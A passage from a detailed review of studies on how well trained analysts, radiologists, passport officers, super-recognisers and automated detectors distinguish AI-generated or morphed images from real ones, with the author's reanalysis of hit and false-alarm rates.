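### Thirty minutes of training for intelligence analysts

Training might teach reviewers where to look. The most informative experiment with professionals, by Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues, tested 32 US government intelligence analysts. Each analyst judged 40 images, attended a 30-minute remote presentation and judged 40 more. After the researchers removed answers on images that analysts had seen before, 2,544 judgements remained.

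The test set held 50 synthetic images and 47 real photographs, nearly all matched in pairs by subject, pose and scene. The researchers split the set into two halves, A and B. One group of analysts judged A before the training and B after it, and the other group did the reverse. This let the researchers compare untrained and trained analysts on the same pictures.

The presentation covered five kinds of error: impossible anatomy, a waxy or cinematic look, objects that could not work, wrong shadows or reflections, and scenes that do not fit the culture or period they depict. It used 50 synthetic images and seven real photographs. The real photographs, which had ordinary flaws such as compression marks and poor focus, were meant to teach analysts that an oddity does not prove an image is synthetic. The trainer also warned against relying on any single cue.

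Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues report that analysts' accuracy rose by 9 percentage points with training, from 72 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 2.7 to 15.4 points). They attribute most of this to a 14.2-point fall in false alarms (interval 0.7 to 27.7). Hits rose by 4 points, which could be chance. These results suggest that training mainly helped analysts to recognise real photographs, an improvement that earlier training studies had not achieved.

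The regression results in the same paper suggest a smaller and different gain. The 9 points is the difference between the two groups' improvements. Analysts who judged half B first and half A second improved by about 10 points, and those who judged them in the opposite order improved by about 1. Both groups received the training, so subtracting one improvement from the other removes the training's effect and leaves mainly the difference in difficulty between the halves. If A is easier, analysts who judge it second will appear to improve more.

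Comparing untrained and trained verdicts on the same half avoids this problem. The published coefficients, which are rounded, give these results:

| | Half A, before and after | Half B, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Correct overall | 72% → 78% | 68% → 73% |
| Synthetic images caught | 78% → 87% | 77% → 84% |
| Real photographs wrongly flagged | 33% → 29% | 39% → 37% |

Averaged over the halves, accuracy rose by 5 or 6 points, hits rose by about 8 and false alarms fell by about 3. The paper's signal detection analysis, which averages the two orders, fits this reading: d′ rose clearly (p = 0.003), while c moved slightly towards "fake", though not significantly. A large fall in false alarms with a small rise in hits would have moved c the other way. The paper therefore has sound evidence that the analysts became better at telling the images apart, but not that they did so mainly by raising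 fewer false alarms.

No group judged both halves without training, so some of the gain may come from practice. Five test images had also appeared in the presentation, which could account for a point or two of the gain.

The evidence on experience is weaker still. Accuracy rose by 9.2 percentage points among analysts with no experience of digital forensics, 5.4 among those with less than a year and 2.0 among those with more. Each group had only about ten people, and the confidence intervals overlap widely. The inexperienced analysts also started at 63 per cent, against about 74 for the others, so they had more room to improve. These results are not enough reason to exempt experienced staff from the course.

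The paper also reports a gain of 39.8 points on portraits, with apparent losses on full-length figures and posed groups. These estimates also come from subtracting one group's result from another's, so the gain on portraits may only mean that the portraits in one half were easier.

All the synthetic images came from 2024 Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and Firefly models. Nobody has tested whether the same training would help analysts with newer generators. A lesson about merged fingers or floating chairs becomes less useful as generators stop making those mistakes. UNSW's *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds* (2026) reports that such errors have become far less common in generated faces and the most realistic faces no longer show obvious flaws.

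### Do people learn, or only become more suspicious?

Other training studies are often said to make people more suspicious. Bray, Johnson and Kleinberg (2022), in *Testing Human Ability To Detect "Deepfake" Images of Human Faces*, assigned 280 people to four groups. One did an unrelated task, and one looked at 20 examples of synthetic faces. The other two received a list of ten telltale signs, such as mismatched earrings and distorted backgrounds, with two example pictures for each. One of these two groups also saw the signs' names under every test image.

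People with the reminders caught 69 per cent of the synthetic faces, compared with 52 per cent in the untrained group. They also wrongly flagged 40 per cent of the real faces as fake, compared with 32 per cent in the untrained group. Neither overall accuracy nor d′ differed significantly between the four groups. Bray and colleagues concluded that the advice had led people to call more images fake.

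Chen, Seo and colleagues, in *A Study of Training Strategies on Enhancing Human Detection of AI-Synthesized Faces*, tested 237 people before training, after one session and after a second. Some learned about visible errors, some saw real faces beside a synthetic face that shared their sex or ethnicity, and some did both. After the first session, people caught 71 per cent of synthetic faces, up from 52, but they also mistook 41 per cent of real faces for synthetic ones, up from 36.

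Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*, compared five very short lessons with no lesson, using portraits and pictures of everyday scenes and news events. After excluding careless participants, they had 1,112 people in a first sample and 561 in a second, collected to check the results. The best lesson described five kinds of error and showed an example of each. In the first sample it raised hits from 61 to 74 per cent, while false alarms rose from 16 to 20 per cent.

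The table below converts these results to d′ and c, using average hit and false alarm rates. The analysts are the exception, and their changes come from the paper. A negative change in c is a move towards saying "fake".

| Training | Change in d′ | Change in c |
|---|---|---|
| Bray and colleagues: signs with reminders | +0.24 | −0.33 |
| Chen and colleagues: first session | +0.39 | −0.32 |
| Geissler and colleagues: examples, first sample | +0.21 | −0.26 |
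| Geissler and colleagues: examples, second sample | +0.39 | −0.20 |
| Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues: analysts | +0.36 | −0.12 |

In every case people seem to have become somewhat better at telling the images apart and somewhat more inclined to call them fake. The analysts differ less from everyone else than the headline results suggest. Bray and colleagues' gain in d′ could be due to chance, but their groups of 61 to 82 people, judging twenty images each, were too small to reliably detect a modest improvement.

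Chen and colleagues' participants improved in d′ about as much as the analysts did, but the study had no untrained group, so some of the gain could again come from practice. Participants improved even on synthetic faces that earlier researchers had selected for having no obvious flaws. Before training, they called about 36 per cent of these faces fake, the same share as for real faces, so they could not tell the two apart. After one training session, they called about 59 per cent of the synthetic faces and 41 per cent of the real ones fake.

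Some of the lessons tested by Geissler and colleagues may have made people more sceptical of real images, although the researchers say they did not. For the lesson with examples, the 98 per cent confidence interval in the first sample runs from 1 point fewer false alarms (real images judged fake) to 9 points more, and a test for a negligible effect was inconclusive. The second sample showed almost no change in false alarms for that lesson, but a version that turned the errors into a timed game raised false alarms from 17 to 25 per cent.

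Small changes in the false alarm rate matter when fakes are rare. Suppose 10,000 images include 100 fakes, and reviewers make errors at the rates Chen and colleagues measured. After one training session, they would catch 19 more fakes but wrongly flag about 475 more real photographs. At the analysts' rates, they would catch about eight more fakes and wrongly flag about 300 fewer real photographs. They would still flag more than 3,200 real photographs, and the share of flagged images that were fake would rise only from about 2.1 to 2.6 per cent.

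### What makes a lesson work?

Examples seem to help more than descriptions. In Geissler and colleagues' first sample, written advice alone raised hits by 7.5 points, and the same advice with pictures raised them by 13. Neither ten practice images with feedback nor an explanation of how image generators work made a reliable difference. The analysts' presentation had ten times as many synthetic examples as Geissler and colleagues' lesson and drew them from three generators. No experiment has compared the two.

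Training may need to include real photographs as well as fakes. In Chen and colleagues' study, people who studied only errors in synthetic faces became worse at recognising real ones after a second session, falling from 59 to 54 per cent correct. In the groups that had also seen real faces during training, accuracy fell by about one point. The difference between the groups was only a trend. A plausible explanation for it is that training only on fakes teaches people what is suspicious without showing them how often the same features appear in real photographs.

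The signs vary in value. Bray and colleagues counted how often participants cited each sign when they called a face fake, and whether they were right. Mismatched earrings led to about eight correct verdicts for every false alarm. Participants most often cited accessories that "don't make sense", and when they did, they were wrong almost as often as right. Since the test had equal numbers of real and synthetic faces, eight to one is roughly the likelihood ratio for mismatched earrings. Seeing them would raise the chance that a face is fake from 1 per cent to about 7.5 per cent, which justifies another look but not a refusal. This sign helps only when the picture shows a pair of earrings.

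A newer method trains people to notice the overall impression a face makes, rather than giving them a list of errors to look for. Dawel, George and colleagues (2026) used it to train 45 people in *Training humans to detect AI-generated faces*. According to ANU's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud*, the training focused on six qualities: distinctiveness, memorability, proportionality, symmetry, attractiveness and expressiveness. Participants had to learn from experience how these qualities differed between real and synthetic faces, because the trainers did not tell them.

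In Child Magazines, the researchers describe a test in which people had to pick the one synthetic face from a set of three. Average accuracy rose from 40 to 80 per cent after training, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. Greater suspicion could not have raised scores, because everyone had to choose exactly one face. The improvement therefore reflects a better ability to tell synthetic faces from real ones, and a control study by Dawel and colleagues ruled out practice as the explanation.

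A reviewer, though, usually judges one image, with no guarantee of a real one beside it. The researchers trained and tested people on faces from the StyleGAN family of generators, and ANU says they still need to find out whether the skill carries over to other generated faces. The skill has no obvious counterpart for receipts or dented cars, which have no expression to assess. *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* reports that more conventional training on image errors, with feedback, helped people who are exceptional at recognizing faces about as much as it helped others.

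Training can also change how confident people feel. After training, Chen and colleagues' participants were more confident when judging synthetic faces (85 per cent, up from 77) but not real ones. In Bray and colleagues' study, confident participants were no more accurate than hesitant ones. If reviewers escalate only the images they doubt, confident mistakes will never reach a second person. In Dawel and colleagues' study, however, people's confidence became a useful guide to their accuracy only after training.

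### How long do the gains last?

Geissler and colleagues did test this, by inviting participants back two weeks after the lesson to judge a new set of images. In the first sample, people who had studied the examples caught 68 per cent of fakes and the untrained group caught 64 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. In the second sample, the figures were 78 and 69 per cent, a statistically significant difference.

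The higher hit rates overstate what people remembered, because the trained groups also raised more false alarms at the follow-up. Calculated from average rates, their advantage in d′ had shrunk from 0.21 to about 0.08 in the first sample and from 0.39 to about 0.16 in the second. In most groups, between a fifth and a third of participants did not return, which adds uncertainty. The effect of a single lesson lasting a few minutes seems to fade quickly, and these results do not show whether a monthly refresher would prevent that.

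Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues tested the analysts only immediately after their presentation. Chen and colleagues gave a second lesson, but in the same sitting, and overall accuracy fell from 65 to 63 per cent. Repetition may work better when the sessions are days or weeks apart, but none of these experiments included such a gap.

### Reviewers in their own queues

None of these studies measured reviewers deciding their own cases. The analysts work with images professionally, but they judged pictures chosen by the researchers and spent an average of 27 seconds on each. Milliman's quiz included professionals and used relevant pictures, but it wasn't part of a working claims process. The Chen, Bray and Geissler studies all used paid participants recruited online.

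The missing conditions could push error rates in either direction. A working reviewer may be able to compare an image with the claimant's history, a written account and other photographs of the same object. Gao, the seafood seller, found her best evidence by comparing two videos. But quiz participants know that many of the images are fake and only have to find them, while a claims handler also has to check the policy, estimate the loss and answer the customer, and may not be thinking about image generators at all.

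Photographs from honest claimants also differ from test photographs. In the Verisk survey covered by Carrier Management (2026), 52 per cent of American consumers thought it acceptable to adjust the brightness or contrast of a claim photo, and 39 per cent to crop out some of the background. Training that warns reviewers about unnatural colour or missing context could make them suspicious of honest photographs edited in these ways. None of the training experiments included such photographs from real claims.

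An insurer or marketplace could measure its own reviewers by adding images of known origin to their ordinary work and recording the verdicts. Synthetic images are easy to make, but the company must know that the real ones are real without relying on a reviewer's opinion. It could, for instance, have its own staff photograph damaged goods that customers have returned. It would have to repeat the test some weeks after any training, with images from whichever generators claimants were using by then.

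## Does subject expertise help someone spot a fake?

"Expert" can mean someone who knows a subject, someone who knows image forensics, or someone with unusual perceptual ability, whether trained or not. The best-known people in the third group are super-recognisers, who score far above average on tests of remembering and matching faces.

To measure what expertise adds, researchers need experts and non-experts to judge the same images. Many studies tested experts alone, so their scores may reflect only how convincing the fakes were.

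### Seventeen radiologists and 264 X-rays

In the most widely reported study of domain experts, Tordjman and colleagues (2026) showed 17 radiologists 264 X-rays, half of them synthetic. The radiologists came from six countries and ranged from residents to specialists with 40 years' experience, according to Blum's *AI-generated X-rays stump radiologists* (2026).

The study had three phases. In the first, the radiologists saw 154 X-rays of chests, spines and limbs, 77 of them made by GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The researchers did not reveal what they were studying. They asked the radiologists to rate the technical quality of the X-rays and give a diagnosis, then asked whether they had noticed anything unusual. Seven of the 17 mentioned AI-generated images. In the second phase, the researchers told the radiologists that some X-rays were synthetic and asked them to sort real from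 fake. In the third, the radiologists did the same with 110 chest X-rays, half of them made by RoentGen, a Stanford model built to generate such images.

The study's abstract gives 41 per cent, or seven of 17, as the share of radiologists who noticed that the set contained AI-generated X-rays. Many accounts misreport this figure. MedBound Times' *AI-Generated X-Rays Fool Radiologists and Chatbots* and a journal article, *The Other Side of the Stethoscope*, both present it as the share of fakes that unsuspecting radiologists identified. The journal publisher's press release, RSNA's *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), is easy to misread in the same way because it states that "only 41% spontaneously identified AI-generated images". The figure is not an accuracy or a hit rate, and it does not show how many of the 77 fakes each radiologist had recognised.

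The figure is also imprecise because the study had only 17 participants, and the true share of radiologists who would notice could be anywhere from about 22 to 64 per cent. In a hospital it would probably be lower, since far fewer than half the images would be fake and nobody would ask radiologists whether they had noticed anything unusual. On the other hand, Blum reports that 76 per cent of the participants had not known that ChatGPT could make realistic X-rays, and the publicity has presumably informed many of their colleagues since.

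Once warned, the radiologists were about 75 per cent accurate on the ChatGPT images (95 per cent confidence interval 68 to 81) and 70 per cent accurate on the RoentGen images (62 to 78). Individual scores on the ChatGPT set ranged from 58 to 92 per cent. If the radiologists did not favour either answer, 75 per cent corresponds to a d′ of about 1.35, the same as the public's on Northwestern University's photographs of people. The two sets of images are too different for a close comparison, and nobody without medical training judged the X-rays, so the study cannot show whether radiologists are better than the public at spotting fake ones.

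More experienced radiologists did no better than junior ones, but in a group of 17 a correlation has to reach about 0.48 to be statistically significant, so the study rules out only a strong link between experience and accuracy. Musculoskeletal radiologists, who specialise in bones and joints, were significantly more accurate than the rest, although any subgroup of 17 people is small. This fits the signs that participants reported. *Can Radiologists Identify Fake Radiographs Created with AI?* (Hall, 2026) lists overly smooth bones with an outer layer of even thickness (47 per cent of cases), uniform grain (35 per cent) and slightly unnatural soft tissue (30 per cent). Tordjman told RSNA that synthetic fractures look unusually clean and often affect only one side of the bone, which a bone specialist is well placed to notice.

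The first-phase diagnoses show that reading an image is different from authenticating it. The radiologists' diagnoses were about 92 per cent accurate on both real and fake X-rays, according to JUCM, an urgent-care journal. A synthetic X-ray has no patient, so a correct diagnosis means only that the radiologist recognised what the image was made to show. The more faithfully the generator draws a fracture, the easier it is to diagnose and the harder the image is to identify as fake. An insurer that asks a medical adviser whether an X-ray shows a fracture may therefore get a correct "yes" about a fracture that never happened. The radiologists' confidence didn't help distinguish the fakes either, since it was the same for real and fake images.

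The researchers also gave the sorting task to four multimodal models. On images made by GPT-4o, GPT-4o itself scored 85 per cent, GPT-5 scored 83, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick scored 59 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 56. GPT-4o fell to 75.5 per cent on the RoentGen images, much closer to the radiologists' score.

### Can experts catch a plausible fake?

If subject knowledge helps experts spot fakes only when a generator gets the subject wrong, they should do worse as the content becomes more plausible. *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) came close to testing this directly. Four radiologists with 4 to 20 years' experience judged 320 real chest X-rays, each showing one of four diseases, and 1,280 synthetic ones. The researchers wrote the prompts from the real patients' reports and used two newer generators,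 OpenAI's gpt-image-2 and Google's gemini-3-pro-image-preview.

The generator made half of the synthetic X-rays from text alone, so it generated the whole chest. For the other half, it also used a real X-ray of a disease-free person of the same sex and similar age, and added the disease to it. The ribs, heart outline and image grain in this second half could therefore follow a real X-ray.

The radiologists caught 56 per cent of the fakes made from text and 34 per cent of those made by editing a real X-ray. They wrongly flagged 7.6 per cent of the real X-rays. These rates give a d′ of about 1.6 for the text-made fakes and 1.0 for the edited ones. The radiologists caught a smaller share of the edited fakes with both generators and all four diseases, and the difference was largest in absolute terms for the Gemini images. The hardest fakes to spot were gpt-image-2's edits, of which the radiologists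 caught 30 per cent.

This result fits the explanation, but the test does not fully separate the effect of anatomy from that of texture. An edited X-ray has more believable anatomy and also more of the noise and texture of a real one, so radiologists who rely on either would lose clues. Wang and colleagues did not record which clues their readers used. Differences between the diseases offer some evidence that medical knowledge helped most where the medical content was least accurate. The radiologists caught 55 per cent of fakes showing a collapsed lung, compared with 39 to 45 per cent for the other three diseases. On an X-ray, a collapsed lung appears as a fine line along its edge and a change in texture beyond it, details that Wang and colleagues suggest the generators still draw badly.

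The readers caught 45 per cent of the fakes. Their combined d′ was about 1.3, close to the figure that 75 per cent accuracy implies for Tordjman's radiologists, even though the generators were newer. They missed more fakes than those radiologists because they leaned strongly towards answering "real", with a criterion of about 0.8. That lean is striking because four in five images were fake, though the readers had not been told the proportion. It would suit a hospital, where nearly every X-ray is real, but would cause an insurer's fraud team to miss many fakes.

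The radiologists could detect more fakes than their first answers suggest. In a second test, each reader saw every edited X-ray they had accepted as real, next to the real X-ray whose report had supplied the prompt, and had to pick the synthetic one. They chose correctly in 79 per cent of pairs with a gpt-image-2 image and 84 per cent with a Gemini image, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Having a comparison image probably helped, as did knowing that one image in each pair was fake, since a reluctance to say "fake" could no longer cause a miss.

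On the gpt-image-2 pairs, success rates rose with experience, from 61 per cent for the radiologist with four years to 72, 92 and then 98 per cent for the one with 20. With four readers, that order would occur by chance one time in 24. Each reader also saw a different selection of pairs, because each had missed different images. The least experienced reader had accepted 305 of the 320 gpt-image-2 edits as real in the first test. This reader may have been poor at telling fakes from real images or extremely reluctant to call an image fake, and we would need their own false alarm rate to determine which.

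### Microscopists, cardiologists and dermatologists

Earlier tests in other medical fields were mostly used to show that a new generator was good. For *nucleAIzer* (2020), pathologists and biologists picked out synthetic microscope images with about 57 per cent accuracy. In *Using a Visual Turing Test* (2022), nine physicians did no better than guessing on synthetic heart scans. None of them had heard of the type of generator involved, and their average score rose by about 20 per cent on a second attempt. In *MAM-E* (2024), a radiologist with 30 years' experience ranked real and synthetic mammograms with an AUC of 0.49, no better than chance. The last two studies, with nine readers and one reader, are too small to support conclusions about a profession.

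*Experts fail to reliably detect AI-generated histological data* (2024) compares people with and without subject training, which the other studies do not. It used images of stained mouse kidney slices because most people have never seen one, unlike faces and landscapes. Of the 1,021 students recruited at German universities, some trained in reading such slides and some not, 816 completed the test of eight real and eight synthetic images. The generator needed only 3 or 15 real slides as examples to make the synthetic ones. The trained students did better than the untrained ones, but not well enough to be reliable.

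An expert may also have the relevant knowledge and fail to apply it. In *When expertise fails* (2026), 31 dermatologists looked at four pictures of vitiligo, a disease in which patches of skin lose their colour. One picture was synthetic, and residents detected it more often than senior dermatologists did. After learning which picture was fake, the senior doctors named specific biological errors in it, while the residents mostly described an intuitive impression. Perhaps experienced doctors are so used to diagnosing that they look past the errors. But anyone can find fault with a picture after learning that it is fake, and a result from a single fake may reflect that picture more than the doctors.

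### Passport officers and morphed faces

The largest test of professionals concerns morphs, the blended passport photographs mentioned earlier. Kramer, Mireku and colleagues (2019), in *Face morphing attacks*, describe how the fraud works. A man with a clean record blends his photograph with that of a man whose criminal record prevents him from travelling. He submits the blend with his own passport application, and the officer who compares it with his face finds it similar enough. The second man can then travel on the passport because the photograph also resembles him. Inspecting the passport for forgery reveals nothing, since the authorities issued it.

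For *Analyzing Human Observer Ability in Morphing Attack Detection*, Godage, Løvåsdal and colleagues (2022) made such morphs from pairs of people of similar age, sex and appearance, with each face contributing half. Specialists then retouched the morphs to remove doubled edges around the iris and other traces of blending. This is a more traditional kind of forgery than synthetic evidence, but the study is still valuable because most of its participants checked identities for a living. These professionals came from more than 40 countries, and most were government employees.

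In one experiment, 469 professionals and 103 students each judged 400 pairs of photographs. One picture in each pair was a trusted image, typically taken by an automated border gate, and the other was a passport photo that might be a morph. In the second experiment, 410 professionals judged 180 passport photos without a trusted image for comparison. Each score below averages accuracy on genuine photos and accuracy on morphs, so guessing would give 50 per cent.

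| Occupation | With a trusted photo | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Face comparison experts | 72.6% | 64.6% |
| Document examiners, second line | 68.6% | 62.6% |
| Document examiners, third line | 65.7% | 61.5% |
| Border guards | 64.7% | 55.2% |
| Passport and visa case handlers | 63.5% | 56.7% |
| ID experts at embassies, police and ID offices | 63.1% | 57.2% |
| Document examiners, first line | 60.8% | 57.6% |
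| Students | 56.9% | not tested |

The paper's table gives border guards and a miscellaneous group the same scores, to two decimal places, in both experiments, which looks like a copying error. The overall averages fit better if the miscellaneous group's scores are the wrong ones, so the border guards' scores are probably correct.

A trusted photograph, such as a live picture, helps people spot a blended passport photo because they can check whether both show the same person. A face that is half somebody else's will differ from the live picture in places. Software can use this comparison too. Without a trusted photograph, people have to look for traces of blending, and the specialists had removed most of them. The size of the benefit is uncertain because the experiment without a trusted photograph used different faces and lower-quality images.

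Without a trusted photo for comparison, the professionals also wrongly flagged 45 per cent of genuine digital photos. For printed and scanned photos, which some countries accept, the rate rose to 60 per cent. At that rate, a passport office would question more than half of its honest applicants. The professionals also missed fewer morphs after printing and scanning, 32 per cent instead of 38, so part of the change was greater suspicion. But their ability to tell morphs from genuine photos, measured by d′, also fell from about 0.4 to 0.2.

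Face comparison experts, who match faces in difficult cases and testify in court, were significantly better than the other professionals. Twelve of the 44 scored above 90 per cent when they had a trusted photo. But one scored 24 per cent, far below guessing, so holding the job doesn't guarantee accuracy. About a quarter of the 150 case handlers scored below 50 per cent.

Length of training made little difference to scores. With a trusted photo, scores did not differ significantly between people with no training in face comparison and people with varying amounts, including more than five years. Without one, the paper also reports no significant difference, although its p-value of 0.018 meets the usual standard for significance. Even there, people with 6 to 12 months of training did best, at 62.5 per cent, and people with more than five years did worst, at 57. Training in document examination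 made no significant difference in either experiment. Godage and colleagues point out that most such courses give morphs little attention, so people with years of service may not have had much practice at finding them. Kramer and colleagues cite an earlier finding that passport officers are no better than students even at ordinary face matching.

Practice on the task seems to matter more. In the experiment with trusted photos, average accuracy rose from 57.5 per cent on the first hundred pairs to 69.5 per cent on the last, a larger difference than the one between border guards and students. Participants saw their overall score after each hundred pairs but did not learn which answers were wrong. Some of the improvement may be specific to the test, because it used only 48 people's faces and each came up about eight times.

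### People who work with pictures

Photographers and designers know how photographs are made, though they have no special knowledge of bones or passports. *Interpretation of AI-Generated vs. Human-Made Images* (Velásquez-Salamanca, Martín-Pascual and Andreu-Sánchez, 2025) compared 71 visual professionals with 90 other adults. The professionals had formal education or at least two years' work in a field such as photography, film, design or advertising. Everybody judged 24 synthetic images and eight ordinary ones from a stock library, covering portraits, landscapes, everyday scenes and close-ups of objects.

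The professionals caught 62 per cent of the synthetic images and the others 60 per cent, which is about the same. The professionals did better on the real images, wrongly calling 17 per cent of them synthetic, compared with 25 per cent for the others. Sensitivity (d′) was about 1.25 for the professionals and 0.93 for the others. The professionals probably did better because people who light and retouch photographs know that a polished picture can be real. When fakes are rare, an expert who clears genuine images is more useful than one who finds a few more fakes. However, the result for real images comes from only eight stock photographs, a kind of image that professionals see constantly and claimants seldom submit.

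In 2024, Ha and colleagues compared human artists with detection software. According to a summary by Velásquez-Salamanca and colleagues, good commercial detectors exceeded 98 per cent accuracy, but artists still outperformed software at certain specialised tasks. The comparison is now mainly of historical interest because both the generators and the detectors have changed.

### Does forensic knowledge help more?

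Studies of people with expertise in fakes are fewer and smaller. Liu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *MIRROR*, asked 50 people to judge pictures from a collection of more than 30,000 synthetic images made by 27 generators. The participants were lay users, computer vision experts and specialists in detecting AI-generated images. Lay users scored 76.9 per cent and computer vision experts 88.3 per cent. The detection specialists rank highest in the paper's chart, above the 89.6 per cent scored by MIRROR, the detector the paper introduces. Liu and colleagues treat the specialists' score as the limit of human ability.

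Liu and colleagues attribute the vision experts' lead to their long exposure to real images, which gives them a mental standard for comparison. In support, they report that lay users also improved when they could see real reference images. The explanation is plausible but untested, because computer vision experts probably see many generated images at work as well, and the experiment could not separate the two kinds of exposure.

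Familiarity with a particular type of forgery may help a great deal in spotting it. Godage and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment in which 14 observers who knew morphing extremely well judged 97 per cent of single images correctly, while 42 inexperienced observers got 79 per cent right. Five out of six images were morphs, so calling every image a morph would have scored 83 per cent, and the experienced group must also have recognised many of the genuine photos. In Godage and colleagues' own study, face comparison experts working without a trusted photo scored only 65 per cent. Better-retouched morphs could explain some of that gap, as could the difference between knowing faces and knowing morphs.

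The intelligence analysts described in the previous section provide weaker evidence. Before training, those with some digital forensics experience did better than those with none, but the groups were very small.

### Super-recognisers

Super-recognisers help answer this question because their ability is perceptual and untaught. In *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, Gray, Davis and colleagues compared them with people of ordinary ability. Super-recognisers had to score at least two standard deviations above the mean on three or more face tests. The synthetic faces came from a version of the image generator StyleGAN3 trained on faces, and participants judged them one at a time.

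Without training, 63 super-recognisers caught 41 per cent of the synthetic faces, and two control groups caught 31 and 30 per cent. The super-recognisers' d′, a measure of how well they told real faces from synthetic ones, was almost exactly zero, which is no better than guessing. The controls' d′ was about −0.5, which is worse than guessing, because they called real faces fake more often than they did synthetic ones. All three groups leaned towards "real" to a similar degree, so the super-recognisers did better because they were better at telling the faces apart.

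A negative d′ is possible because ordinary people notice a difference between real and AI-generated faces but draw the wrong conclusion from it. Generators of this type tend to produce faces close to the average, without the irregularities that make a real face distinctive. An average face seems familiar, and people take that as a sign that it is real. In *Too good to be true*, Dunn, White and colleagues found that super-recognisers were more likely to call a face AI-generated the more average it was, while controls showed no such pattern. The 36 super-recognisers outperformed a typical sample by 15 per cent and a group of motivated, higher-performing controls by 7 per cent. The smaller figure suggests that about half of the apparent advantage came from trying harder or from being somewhat better observers in general.

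UNSW adds that Dunn's team had screened out faces with obvious flaws, which makes it unlikely that super-recognisers simply spot more mistakes. Gray and colleagues reached the same view by training new groups of super-recognisers and controls for about five minutes on rendering errors, such as a tooth in the middle of the mouth. If super-recognisers had already been relying on these errors, the training should have helped them less than it helped the controls, but both groups gained about equally. After training, super-recognisers caught 64 per cent of the synthetic faces (d′ = 0.74) and controls caught 51 per cent (d′ near zero).

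A d′ of 0.74 is still low for practical use. A trained super-recogniser with the nearly neutral criterion that Gray and colleagues measured would wrongly flag about 36 per cent of real faces. Results were similar when participants saw a real and a synthetic face together and had to choose between them. Super-recognisers were right 54 per cent of the time without training and 64 per cent with it, compared with 42 and 48 per cent for online participants of ordinary ability.

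The ability does carry over to some other manipulated faces. In *The super‐recogniser advantage extends to the detection of digitally manipulated faces*, Davis, Robertson and colleagues (2025) found that super-recognisers were better than controls at judging whether passport photos had been altered. Taking longer did not explain their advantage. Face test scores, self-rated ability and response times together explained more than 20 per cent of the variation in performance, leaving most of it unexplained. Gray and colleagues mention an experiment with deepfake videos in which super-recognisers had no advantage.

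### How much does each kind of expertise add?

The table shows the comparisons between experts and others, converted to d′. Where a study reports only accuracy, the conversion assumes that people favoured neither answer. The results in each row are based on different images, so only the gap within a row is informative.

| Experts and comparison group | Experts' d′ | Others' d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Visual professionals and other adults (Velásquez-Salamanca and colleagues) | 1.25 | 0.93 |
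| Border guards and students, with a trusted photo (Godage and colleagues) | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| Face comparison experts and students, with a trusted photo (Godage and colleagues) | 1.20 | 0.35 |
| Computer vision experts and lay users (Liu and colleagues) | 2.38 | 1.47 |
| Super-recognisers and online participants, untrained (Gray and colleagues) | 0.02 | −0.49 |
| Super-recognisers and online participants, trained (Gray and colleagues) | 0.74 | −0.07 |

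Every group of experts did better than non-experts, so the popular claim that experts are no better than anyone else is too strong. But visual professionals and border guards had an advantage of only 0.3 to 0.4, about as much as members of the public gained from the short lessons described in the previous section. The groups with an advantage of 0.8 or more had skills that closely matched the task: face comparison experts with two faces to compare, computer vision experts judging generated images, and super-recognisers who had just learned what rendering errors look like.

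None of these comparisons show whether the job produced the skill. Face comparison units may recruit people who were always good with faces, and the weak effect of years of training supports this explanation. If so, an employer who wants the skill might do better to test candidates than to send existing staff on a long course. Participants in Godage and colleagues' study judged several hundred images, enough to identify strong individuals much more reliably than a ten-image quiz can.

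These experiments tested only whether people could identify synthetic images, but a claims expert can also check whether an image's content fits the rest of the claim. A doctor may see that a fracture is in the wrong place for the fall the claimant describes, or that an old injury is missing from an otherwise convincing X-ray. The patient's earlier X-rays could serve as a reference, as the border gate's photograph does for a passport officer. This kind of check can work even when the generator makes no anatomical mistakes, but a fraudster could pass much of it by editing a genuine X-ray of his own body, which Wang and colleagues warn is now possible.

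Forensic knowledge should carry over best from one subject to another, because noise, compression and editing traces occur in pictures of every kind. But the evidence for it is the most limited, coming from 14 observers of morphs, some of Liu and colleagues' 50 participants and a few analysts. They all judged pictures by eye, whereas a forensic specialist in a real case would normally start from the original file.

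## When do automated detectors fail?

A purpose-built classifier learns whatever features separate the real and synthetic images in its training set, so it needs no knowledge of bones, crabs or passports. These features are often by-products of how one generator assembles its pixels, such as a faint regular pattern in the texture or an unusual balance between coarse and fine detail. A classifier can find them even in a picture whose content would satisfy an expert, but a generator that works differently may leave none of them.

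Detectors can also learn the wrong difference between real and synthetic images. If the real photographs in a collection are compressed files and the synthetic ones are not, a classifier can score well just by recognising compression. For this reason, Liu and colleagues compressed their synthetic training images to match the real ones. In *REALIS*, Gushchin, Abud and colleagues (2026) removed more of these shortcuts from a collection of 1.43 million images. They wrote each prompt from a description of a real photograph, so that both groups show the same subjects, and applied the same quality limits to both. High scores on collections without such precautions may not reflect any ability to find generator traces.

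### When the fakes are familiar

Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Is this real?*, found one of the largest advantages for a detector over people. They had 2,203 students rate 200 faces each, half real and half made by StyleGAN2, an older face generator. The students called 31 per cent of the synthetic faces fake, but also 33 per cent of the real ones, so they could not tell the two apart. A neural network already known to detect traces of this family of generators well classified 97 per cent of each kind correctly (a d′ of about 3.8).

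The choice of images helped the machine, because the researchers had discarded synthetic faces with visible distortions. This removed the clues people use but left the pixel statistics intact. Even so, a second classifier, which relied on frequency patterns alone, correctly classified only 79 per cent of the same kind of faces.

The result reversed when the team tested videos from a collection the detectors had not been trained on. The better of two detectors caught 83 per cent of the fake videos but also flagged 86 per cent of the real ones. Most of its scores were above 0.9, so it wrongly flagged real people with high confidence. A separate group of 1,901 students caught only 50 per cent of the fakes but flagged 25 per cent of the real videos. The students were therefore better at telling real from fake, with a d′ of about 0.7 compared with roughly zero for the detector, although an organisation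 that knew only the hit rates would have chosen the detector.

### Morphs from known and unknown software

NIST's more tightly controlled tests of morph detection show the same problem. NIST keeps its test photographs secret so developers cannot train on them, uses both public and undisclosed morphing methods, and compares hit rates at a fixed false alarm rate.

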